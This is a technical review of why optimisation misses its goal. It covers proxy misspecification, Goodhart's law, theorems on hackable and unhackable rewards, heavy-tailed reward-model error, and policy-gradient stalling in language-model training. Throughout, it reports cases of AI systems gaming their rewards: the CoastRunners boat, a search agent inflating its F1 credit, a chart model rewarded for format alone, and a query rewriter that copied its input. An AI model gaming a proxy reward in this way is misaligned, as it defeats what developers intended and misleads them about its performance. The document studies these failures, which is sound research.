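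A search can fail even on a landscape without bad local minima. Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can represent some logical functions. They prove that, for any target the network can represent exactly, every local minimum is global if its weights are the smallest that compute the same function. But those targets include parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. Gradient descent can't learn the class of parity functions in a reasonable number of steps.

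Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points may be responsible. For the parity of n bits, they find a half-learned solution where the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1) within a small distance r. With 64 bits the exponent is 33, so halving the distance makes that limit about 8.6 billion times smaller. The loss can still fall from this saddle, but it would be very hard to distinguish from a minimum using only local information. Something milder may have happened in the physics-informed networks, where the paper speculates that flat regions stopped plain gradient descent while a method with momentum kept going.

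This evidence makes it reasonable to expect that training a large network will usually avoid bad local minima. It doesn't guarantee that any particular run will avoid them, unless a proof covers that network, and most of the proofs cover simplified models. Baritompa and Stephens accepted that popular methods work well on real problems and concluded that real functions must be nicer than arbitrary ones. But this niceness is a property of the whole function, and they wanted researchers to express it in numbers that a search could use, such as L.

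Training losses often have a known lower bound. A squared error can't be negative, so a network that reaches zero has found a global minimum, however rugged the landscape is. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a run that ended above zero had clearly failed to find one, because the teacher's own weights give zero error. With real data, noise usually keeps the lowest achievable loss above zero, and nobody knows its exact value. Many rewards have no known maximum either, so, as in Jueng's grid, nobody can tell from the score alone that a search has failed.

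## Why a perfect search of the proxy can still miss the goal

Someone who scored all thirteen options in the example on U would know for certain that x = 9 scores highest. But V is 3 at x = 9 and 8 at x = 7. Measuring U further can't reveal this, because every option has already been scored.

The argument is simpler than the one about the hidden bump:

1. Take two possible goals, V₁ and V₂, that share the proxy U.
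2. The search measures only U and chooses each new option from its earlier measurements.
3. It therefore takes the same measurements in the same order, and stops at the same option, whichever goal is the real one.
4. If V₁ and V₂ have different values at that option, nothing in the record of the search shows which value is right.

In the example, V₁ could be the row for V, and V₂ could be a copy of the row for U. The thirteen proxy scores are the same in both cases, but x = 9 is the best option under V₂ and falls 5 short of the best under V₁.

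The hidden bump has to fit into a gap between samples, so a search can rule it out by sampling everywhere, or by using a known limit on how fast the function changes. Neither helps here, because both concern U alone. What helps is knowledge of how U and V are related. The simplest kind is a cap δ on the error, so that U and V never differ by more than δ. If u is the top of U and v is the top of V, then

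V(u) ≥ U(u) − δ ≥ U(v) − δ ≥ V(v) − 2δ.

If U differs from V by at most δ at every option, a perfect search of U loses at most 2δ. In the thirteen-option row the largest error is 6, so the guarantee is a loss of at most 12. This is useless because V only ranges from 0 to 8, so no choice could lose more than 8. One could also measure V directly at x = 9. That would rule out V₂, but only because it supplies information that measurements of U do not.

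People rarely know a useful bound on the error between the proxy U and the goal V. Much of the theory therefore concerns weaker assumptions about how U and V are related that would still make U safe to maximise, or at least show how far one can safely optimise it.

### Proxies that preserve the ranking

Large errors in a proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the goal plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the options are still in the right order, so the highest-scoring option is still the best one.

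*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward. It compares policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A goal and a proxy are hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. An unhackable proxy can still give the same expected reward to two policies whose expected true rewards differ.

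One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values each clean room at 1.

- A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no plan with more points is worth less to the owner.
- A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable. Cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would value the second plan twice as much.

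Ignoring small differences in value also makes a proxy hackable in some cases but not in others. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy of one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score more than the kitchen alone (two points against one) but are worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3).

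These proxies are safe only if the robot never acts at random. If it can, the proxy that ignores the kitchen may rank two policies in the wrong order. If the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, its expected proxy reward and expected true reward are both 0.6. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, its expected proxy reward falls to 0.5, but its expected true reward rises to 1.5.

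Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a region where every action probability can be adjusted a little in either direction. On such a set, a goal and a proxy can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value, so no useful proxy is both simpler than the goal and safe.

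To calculate a policy's expected reward, multiply the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, then add up the results. Skalse and colleagues call these frequencies visit counts, and later visits may be given less weight. Because expected reward is a weighted sum, each reward function has one direction in the space of visit counts in which it rises fastest. If these directions differ at all for two reward functions U and V, some small step raises U and lowers V. There is no such step only if the directions are the same, in which case U and V rank all policies in the same order.

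Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. Considering only the policies that training is likely to produce therefore may not avoid the problem.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues state that any goal has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal, provided the set has at least two distinguishable policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. This rules out sets of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one. If the goal ranks one of the two above the other, any proxy that isn't constant either agrees with that ranking, and so is equivalent to the goal, or reverses it, and so is hackable.

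*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also examines a case where the reward is correct but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. The proxy is then the expected reward computed with that model. The conclusion for large sets of policies is much the same. The model will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies as the real environment does, or unless one of the two makes all policies equal. For finite sets, the paper finds no counterpart to the guarantee that a safe proxy exists. Correcting the reward is therefore not enough to remove misspecification if the search takes place in a simulator.

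### A climb with no false peaks

A proxy and a goal are a hackable pair if they rank just two policies in opposite orders, but a search might never visit those policies. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study how well policies meet the goal along the path a search takes in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

They also represent each policy by its visit counts. In a finite environment, the possible visit counts form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, and its corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Expected reward is linear on this solid. A linear function is concave, so by the argument in the previous section every local peak is global. A climber in this space cannot get stuck on a lower peak of the proxy. (A neural network's visit counts do not depend linearly on its internal settings, so actual training can still get stuck.)

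A two-dimensional example shows how the goal can still fall. Suppose an agent makes two separate choices, and takes a certain action with probability x in the first and y in the second. Its possible policies are the points (x, y) of the unit square. Let the proxy be U = x + 0.5y and the goal be V = x − 0.5y, and suppose the agent starts at the centre, where both probabilities are 0.5.

The proxy rises fastest in the direction (1, 0.5). The climber moves in that direction until it reaches the right-hand edge of the square, where x = 1 and cannot increase further. It can still raise U by increasing y, so it moves up the edge to the corner.

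| Point (x, y) | Proxy U | Goal V |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.75) | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The climb ends at the global maximum of the proxy U, but along the way the goal V rises from 0.25 to 0.625 and then falls to 0.5. V is highest at (1, 0), where it equals 1. Raising x increases both functions, while raising y increases U and lowers V. At first x and y rise together, and V gains more from x than it loses from y. Once x reaches its limit, only y continues to rise, so V falls.

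As long as the angle between the proxy U and the goal V is less than 90 degrees and the path has not met a boundary, a step in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the goal. At a boundary the path has to turn, and the goal may then start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that it can fall only if the angle between proxy and goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the boundary. In this example the two angles are about 53 and 27 degrees, so a fall is possible. If the goal were x + 0.2y, only 15 degrees from the proxy, it would keep rising all the way to the corner.

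A real environment has many more dimensions and boundaries than the square, so the path may turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. In the square, it is 1.118 on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second. The path turns further away from the proxy's direction as it goes on, and they use this to explain why harder optimisation makes the goal more likely to fall.

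To estimate how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 situations. In each one they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the goal, and blended it with the other in different proportions to produce proxies at increasing distances from the goal. They then computed the policies that result from increasing optimisation pressure on each proxy. They found Goodharting in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points, and call it "a common (albeit not universal) phenomenon".

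That figure includes any fall, however small, and depends on how the researchers drew the rewards. People design real proxies rather than drawing them at random, so the share for real proxies could be higher or lower. The experiment does show that Goodharting can happen without a clever adversary or a trap in the environment, since random rewards in ordinary small environments produced it about a fifth of the time.

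### Stopping before the goal can fall

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Suppose one knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, but not in which direction the goal lies. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's own direction, then some goal within θ of the proxy falls along that step exactly when φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. This is the same as saying that

(gain in U per unit of distance) < sin θ × (the steepest possible gain).

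Karwowski and colleagues stop the climb just before the first step that satisfies this inequality.

In the square, the steepest possible gain is 1.118 and the sine of 53 degrees is about 0.8, so the threshold is their product, 0.894. The first stretch of the path gains 1.118 per unit, which is above the threshold, so the climber continues. The second gains only 0.5, so the climber stops at (1, 0.75), the point on the path where V is highest. It does not reach (1, 0), which is far from the path.

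How well the rule works depends on θ, the assumed bound on the angle. Someone who wrongly set it at 20 degrees would get a threshold of 0.38, carry on to the corner and lose what the rule was meant to protect. Karwowski and colleagues accept that with too small a bound, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. Too large a bound is safe but wasteful. If the goal were really x + 0.2y, a bound of 53 degrees would stop the climb at a value of 1.15, although 1.2 is available at the corner.

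In their experiments, where they knew the angle, the rule prevented a fall every time, but it also lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. The losses were lowest in the environments with random transitions, where half the runs lost almost nothing, and highest in the grids with a cliff. In some runs the rule increased the reward. The losses are high because the rule stops as soon as the reward under any goal within the angle would fall, even though it would still be rising under most of the others.

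The rule also needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in a large environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how people built the proxy, or from a sample of expert judgements of the true reward. The two-goals argument applies here too, because measuring U alone cannot give the angle between U and V.

### Errors with thin and thick tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take a different approach and treat the proxy's error as random. They write the proxy as U = V + error and assume at first that the error is independent of V. The optimiser draws many options and keeps only those with the highest proxy scores, rather than climbing. They then examine how the average V of the kept options changes as the selection becomes stricter.

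Whether a very high proxy score indicates a high true value, V, depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become less likely as their size increases. Suppose V is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and an option's proxy score is 10. The error must be 10 if V is 0, and 9 if V is 1. The table shows how many times as likely V = 1 is as V = 0.

| Distribution of the error | U = 10 | U = 100 |
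|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 13,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to 1/error³·⁵ | 1.45 | 1.04 |

With a normal error, an error of 99 is so much more likely than one of 100 that a high score is overwhelming evidence for the better option. With an exponential error, the ratio between the probabilities of an error and one a point larger stays the same however large the errors are, so beyond some point a higher score gives no new information. With a power-law error, that ratio falls towards 1 as the errors grow. Someone who sees a score of 100 should then conclude that a freak error produced it, and knows hardly more about V than before.

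El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average V of the survivors rises and then levels off as selection on the proxy U tightens. They call this a weak Goodhart effect. With a power-law error, V and U become negatively correlated among the survivors, and the average V rises and then falls back to 0.5, its value with no selection. They call this a strong Goodhart effect. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker, and U remains an excellent guide to V if the error's tail is thin enough.

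The ordinary correlation between proxy and goal does not distinguish these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot examples in which the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, which gives a correlation above 0.9999. The average V levels off at about 0.99 when the error is exponential, but ends at 0.5 when an error of the same size follows a power law.

They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the error has a thick tail. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe selection is about the top half of the options. At 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent, and safely keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits are alarming for anyone who hires, funds or admits people by score, but they apply only where errors have thick tails. With normal errors, the same selection would be fine.

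*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds a similar division for language models trained with a reward model, a network that estimates human preferences. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the estimate's error has a light tail, relaxing the penalty lets the true value of the best policy rise without limit. When the error has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the original model. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that heavy-tailed quantities are common in practice and may appear in future sources of reward.

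Independence between the goal and the error is a strong assumption. In CoastRunners, the boat scored highly because it abandoned the race, so the size of the error depended on how badly the boat was doing in the race. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of V, but has a thicker tail where V is lower. Stricter selection on U then drives the average V down without limit.

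Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two further cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal and centred on zero, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is roughly

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between V and U, and the denominator is the variance of U. So if the two are positively correlated before selection, selecting harder on U improves V indefinitely. For example, with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the average goal is 80 per cent of the threshold. The correlation among the survivors still shrinks towards zero, which would falsely alarm an observer who tracked nothing else, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign because V keeps rising.

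In their second case, the goal V has an exponential distribution, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when V is close to zero, its minimum. Selecting for a high proxy score U drives V to that minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. At a threshold of 100, their formula for high thresholds gives an average V of about 0.0001 with a thick tail and 0.00000001 with a thinner one. This is because, with a thinner tail, an error large enough to pass the threshold is plausible only if V is extremely low. The usual advice to worry about thick tails is therefore reliable only when the error depends little on the goal, and nobody can check that from the proxy scores.

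### The same error in two places

Wahi's model shows that where an error occurs can matter as much as its size. The model has five possible outputs, labelled a to e, so one can compute everything exactly. It does not involve a language model.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
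| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The largest error is 0.9 for both proxies. Proxy A's is on e, which the system almost never produces at the start, while proxy B's is on a, which the system produces half the time.

In best-of-n, the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Wahi gives a formula for how often the system keeps each output, and the expected rewards follow from it.

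| Number of draws | Proxy A score | True reward under A | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | practically 0 |

Under proxy A, more draws first turn up c, the best output, and then the overrated d and e. The true reward peaks at eight draws and falls below its starting level by a hundred, while the proxy score keeps rising. Under proxy B, the true reward never rises, because the overrated output is already common and even a second draw makes it more common.

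Wahi tries two other methods on the same outputs. One smoothly shifts probability towards outputs with high proxy scores. Under A, the true reward climbs to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Under B, it falls from the start. The other method is a stand-in for editing a prompt, and can shift probability only along one fixed scale and by a limited amount. The true reward ends at 0.60 under A, because the method cannot concentrate probability on e, but at 0.04 under B. These limits protect against rare errors but not common ones.

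Distance from the starting behaviour is therefore an imperfect warning sign that the proxy overstates the true reward. In another of Wahi's examples, one system moves about twenty times as far as a second, by a standard measure of divergence, yet the proxy overstates its true reward by 0.15, compared with 0.4 for the second. The gap is smaller because the first system moves away from the output that the proxy overrates.

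Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of true reward rising and then falling in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their result as true reward growing at first like the square root of the permitted divergence, then declining.

### Imperfect proxies that do no harm

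One objection is that many proxies work well even though nearly all are imperfect. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. They call their own definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also observed in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

The definition is strict partly because it treats both kinds of misordering alike. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward. This makes the two rewards a hackable pair, even though the robot would never have discovered that behaviour and its owner loses nothing without it. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each misordering by the chance that a search will find it.

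*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the definition starts with a reference policy under which proxy and goal are correlated. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

By this standard, the thirteen-option proxy is acceptable. If the reference policy picks an option at random, the correlation is about 0.5 and the average goal value is 37/13, or about 2.85. A perfect search of U ends at x = 9, where V is 3, which is slightly better than the random average but misses an option worth 8. Whether that counts as harm depends on what people would otherwise have done.

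The objection is a good reason not to read the unhackability theorem as a forecast. About four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' data points showed no fall in the goal, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails. But a search can miss the best option even if the goal never falls. If the goal in the unit square is y − 0.1x, the same climb raises it from 0.45 to 0.65 to 0.9, while the point (0, 1) would give 1. Showing that a particular proxy is harmless, by any of these definitions, also still requires some knowledge of V.

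### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most recorded cases of reward hacking are benign and that people can usually patch an objective once they find the fault. They argue that this will not last as agents become more capable, because there are too many possible faults to find in advance.

The information a proxy carries about the goal can be measured in bits. A message of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms, so if there are more possible goals than that, some of them must share a proxy, as in the two-goals argument.

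Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, which is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is an extremely capable agent that maximises a function unrelated to what anyone wants, and may rearrange the world to suit that function. They assume that the second outcome is much worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

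Their simplest case goes as follows. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. A fraction q of all outcomes is safe. The environment makes each outcome attainable with probability p, and whoever writes the proxy does not know which ones will be. The agent does know, and brings about the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. For the result to be safe with probability at least t, the proxy must carry at least

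(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the goal.

The expression in square brackets roughly reflects how hard it is to point out a safe outcome, which gets harder as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the chosen outcome may be unattainable. The proxy therefore has to rank more safe outcomes after it, and on average the agent goes through 1/p of them to find one it can bring about. The general theorem has the same form, with q replaced by a figure based on how well an agent does when it maximises an unrelated function.

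With t = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no judgement supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million human judgements, a large but not absurd number. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind for a coding agent whose outcomes are entire future histories of a company's software. The theorem gives only the formula for the bound, so their concern about this case depends on guesses. They guess that specifying a single history might take terabytes, and that each history is so unlikely to be attainable that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them.

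The most doubtful assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the probability that the agent can attain at least one outcome in a given group.

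Grouping outcomes can greatly reduce the factor 1/p, where p is the probability that the agent can attain an outcome, or at least one outcome in a group. If a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent can attain at least one of them with a probability of about 63 per cent, so the factor drops from a million to about 1.6. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. If they always are, grouping does not reduce the factor at all.

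Neither assumption seems right for every kind of outcome. A capable agent that cannot keep the power on in one way can often do it in another, which favours large, attainable groups. But the outcomes in a group must be alike in everything people care about, and the power can stay on in futures that are terrible in other ways. How much information a safe proxy needs depends largely on how well human values generalise from one outcome to another, which the theorem takes as given.

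Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, optimised with some positive level of pressure, leads the agent to do better on the true reward than the best uninformed policy. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. It does not give the right level of pressure. In Wahi's model that level is eight draws under proxy A, and one can find it only by looking at the column of true rewards.

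## How reinforcement learning settles on mediocre answers

Developers often train language models by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of outputs that score above the model's current average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that this method can leave a model producing mediocre answers for an extremely long time, even if the reward is exactly what the developer wants. In that case U and V are the same function, so the problem comes entirely from the search.

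### How a common answer outgrows a better one

Treat each complete output as one option. The model gives every output a logit, which is an unnormalised log-probability. The output's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Its advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. In the simplest case, where training can change each logit separately, Shang and colleagues' rule is

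growth rate of an output's logit = its probability × its advantage.

How strongly training reinforces an output depends on both its advantage and its probability, so a common, mediocre output can be reinforced more than a better but rare one. When training learns from samples, a rare output has little influence partly because it seldom appears among them. Shang and colleagues point out that the probability factor remains even when training computes the exact gradient over all outputs.

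Suppose a model has three possible outputs, and its average reward is 0.099 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0505.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth rate of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.9 | 0 | −0.0505 | −0.04545 |
| Mediocre | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.4495 | 0.04450 |
| Best | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9495 | 0.00095 |

The best output has about twice the advantage of the mediocre one, but the mediocre one is 99 times as common, so its logit grows about 47 times as fast.

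Solving the equations approximately shows what happens next. One unit of time here is about ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Time | Bad | Mediocre | Best | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0017 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00035 | 0.495 |
| 7,000 | 0.00016 | 0.9998 | 0.00008 | 0.500 |

At first, both of the better outputs gain probability at the expense of the bad one. Once the mediocre output has more than about half of the total probability, it also takes probability from the best output. By time 7,000, the best output is about a twelfth as likely as it was at the start. A training run with 96 samples per update would draw it about once in 130 updates. The best output takes over only at around time 28,000, and the average reward stays close to 0.5 for almost all of that time.

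If the mediocre output earned 0 instead of 0.5, the best output would take over at around time 600, nearly 50 times sooner.

Training can stall in this way because it adjusts logits, and the gradient for each logit shrinks as the output's probability falls. The previous section described gradient ascent in the space of visit counts, where this stalling cannot happen.

The model in this example has not reached a peak, because the best output's advantage is always positive and so its logit never stops growing. Mei and Osband (2026) note in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that policy gradient with separate logits provably reaches the optimum eventually, but can take exponentially long. In their example, three options have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, and training needed more than 7,000 updates to escape a suboptimal option. *On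 the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that a policy with starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was already quite close to the optimum after 100 updates.

Real training runs stop long before the theoretical limit, so a run that ends on the plateau is still an exploration failure in practice. Mei and Osband propose an update rule that gives less weight to outputs that score below average, especially rare ones. In their example, this rule escapes the plateau much faster, but they also construct a case with shared parameters where it can settle on a suboptimal policy.

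When several agents learn together, they can get stuck permanently on a suboptimal solution. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a cooperative task in which two agents choose their actions independently. One pair of actions is strictly better than another, but from some starting points policy gradient converges to the worse pair.

### The theorem on stalling

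Shang and colleagues prove that the stall can last arbitrarily long. They compare two training runs from the same starting point, one using the true reward and the other using a proxy that differs only in giving the mediocre output the same low reward as the bad ones. For any length of time T, if the best output starts out rare enough, the true-reward run takes at least T longer than the proxy run to bring the average true reward close to its maximum.

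The theorem assumes that:

- every output has its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps;
- there is one best output and one mediocre output, both with positive rewards, and all the others share a single reward of zero or less;
- the best output starts below a certain small probability;
- the bad outputs together start with a probability between about 5 and 10 per cent of the mediocre output's reward.

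The best output starts with probability p. In the first run, the mediocre output's logit grows so much faster than the best output's that the best output's probability falls until the mediocre output is almost certain. The gradient nearly vanishes there, and Shang and colleagues show that reaching the target takes a time of at least a constant times p^(−14/13). In the second run, probability moves straight to the best output, and reaching the target takes at most another constant times p^(−1). The first bound grows faster as p shrinks, so the gap between the two runs can become arbitrarily large.

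The theorem's assumptions are quite restrictive. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so the bad outputs can start with at most 10 per cent of the probability, and the mediocre output must start with nearly all the rest. The three-output example above illustrates the mechanism but doesn't meet these assumptions, because its bad output starts at 0.9.

The guarantee is also weak for realistic values of p, because the two exponents differ by only 1/13. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a target average of 0.75, the theorem's constants make the first bound larger than the second only when p is below about 10⁻⁶¹. The gap actually appears at much larger values of p, but these bounds can't prove it there.

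Shang and colleagues showed this in simulations with five outputs, where the best earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and the other three earned −1. The mediocre output started at a probability of 0.5 and the best at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. In each case the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated there, and it stayed longest when the best output started at 0.05. When they gave the mediocre output a reward of −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. The same pattern appeared when training used samples instead of exact gradients.

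In a real language model, training that changes the probability of one output also changes the probability of others. Shang and colleagues extend the rule to include this effect, so that each output changes every other output's logit by the product of its probability, its advantage and a measure of how similar the two outputs are inside the model. If the mediocre and best outputs are similar, training on the mediocre one can help the model learn the best one, and in extreme cases the model may need the mediocre reward to reach the best output at all. If their similarity is negative, the stall gets longer and can become permanent. The theory alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a particular mediocre answer will help or hinder the model in reaching the best one.

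### When an error in the reward helps

Training on a proxy can therefore work better than training on the goal itself. Rewarding a mediocre output below its true value makes the reward less accurate, but it can speed up training because the model is no longer drawn toward that output. The best output still has the highest reward, so this isn't misspecification in the sense used here.

The reverse error, giving a bad output a mediocre reward, does harm because training may stall on that output even though the best output still earns more. The +5 pits in Jueng's grid are a similar case.

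Shang and colleagues also identify two kinds of error that usually make little difference. One is an error on an output that still scores below the starting average, because training generally makes such outputs less likely anyway. The other is an error on an output that is very rare at the start. Their guarantee for rare outputs holds only below a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with training time, so it does not conflict with Wahi's model, in which a rare, overrated output wins after enough draws.

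Shang and colleagues tested whether these distinctions matter in practice for reward models. People usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred answer above the alternatives. Shang and colleagues modified this measure so that it does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the language model's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. Their measure was usually better than ranking accuracy at predicting which reward model would give the largest improvement. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so most of what makes a reward model useful for training remains unexplained.

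### Credit for partly correct answers

Partial credit is a common way to help a model that rarely succeeds. To test whether it can make training stall, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on requests that each carried two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave the model 0.5 for each instruction it followed, while the other gave it 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

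The training used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several outputs for each prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. Under partial credit, an answer that follows only one of the two instructions earns 0.5, which is above average as long as answers that follow neither outnumber answers that follow both. Training can therefore keep reinforcing half-right answers until wholly wrong ones have almost disappeared. By then, fully correct answers may be even rarer.

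When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas rewarding only full success could teach it both. When the two instructions started out about equally likely to be followed, both reward schemes tended to work well. Results were similar for two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families.

With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs in the main experiment, and neither in the rest. If no output in a group is fully correct, they all score 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues also found that, with partial credit, the model quickly learned some pairs of instructions with very unequal starting probabilities, sometimes when the all-or-nothing reward failed. So a difference in starting probability makes a stall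 more likely but doesn't guarantee one. They cite other work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward did better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write formal specifications for programs, provides some support for a reward whose effect changes during training. Its reward for a partly correct attempt is above the group average when few attempts are correct and below it when many are, so the advantage of such an attempt went from positive to negative as the model improved. This change depends on the model producing better attempts in the same group, which it doesn't do when training stalls.

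The failure with two instructions is purely a failure of exploration, because following both earns the most reward under either scheme and is also what the experimenters wanted.

Partial credit can also be misspecified. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent that received partial credit based on its F1 score. The agent's reward held at 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that answered questions about charts but earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while its accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1.

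### A query rewriter that copied its input

In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a more practical task, rewriting search queries so that a retrieval system would find better documents. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system ranks its first ten results. When they reproduced earlier methods, the model tended to settle on copying the query it received.

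Copying the original query was a safe choice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the original queries scored 0.663, while the model's rewrites before training scored 0.637. A typical rewrite therefore did worse than a copy, which gave copying a positive advantage from the start. Copying is also easy because the query is in the model's input. But better rewrites existed, since GPT-4.1, a larger model, scored 0.712 on the same task.

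Wang and colleagues suggest two further reasons. An earlier method prompted the model to leave the query unchanged if it could not find a better one. Many retrieval systems had also been trained on these benchmarks, so even a sensible change of wording could sharply lower the score.

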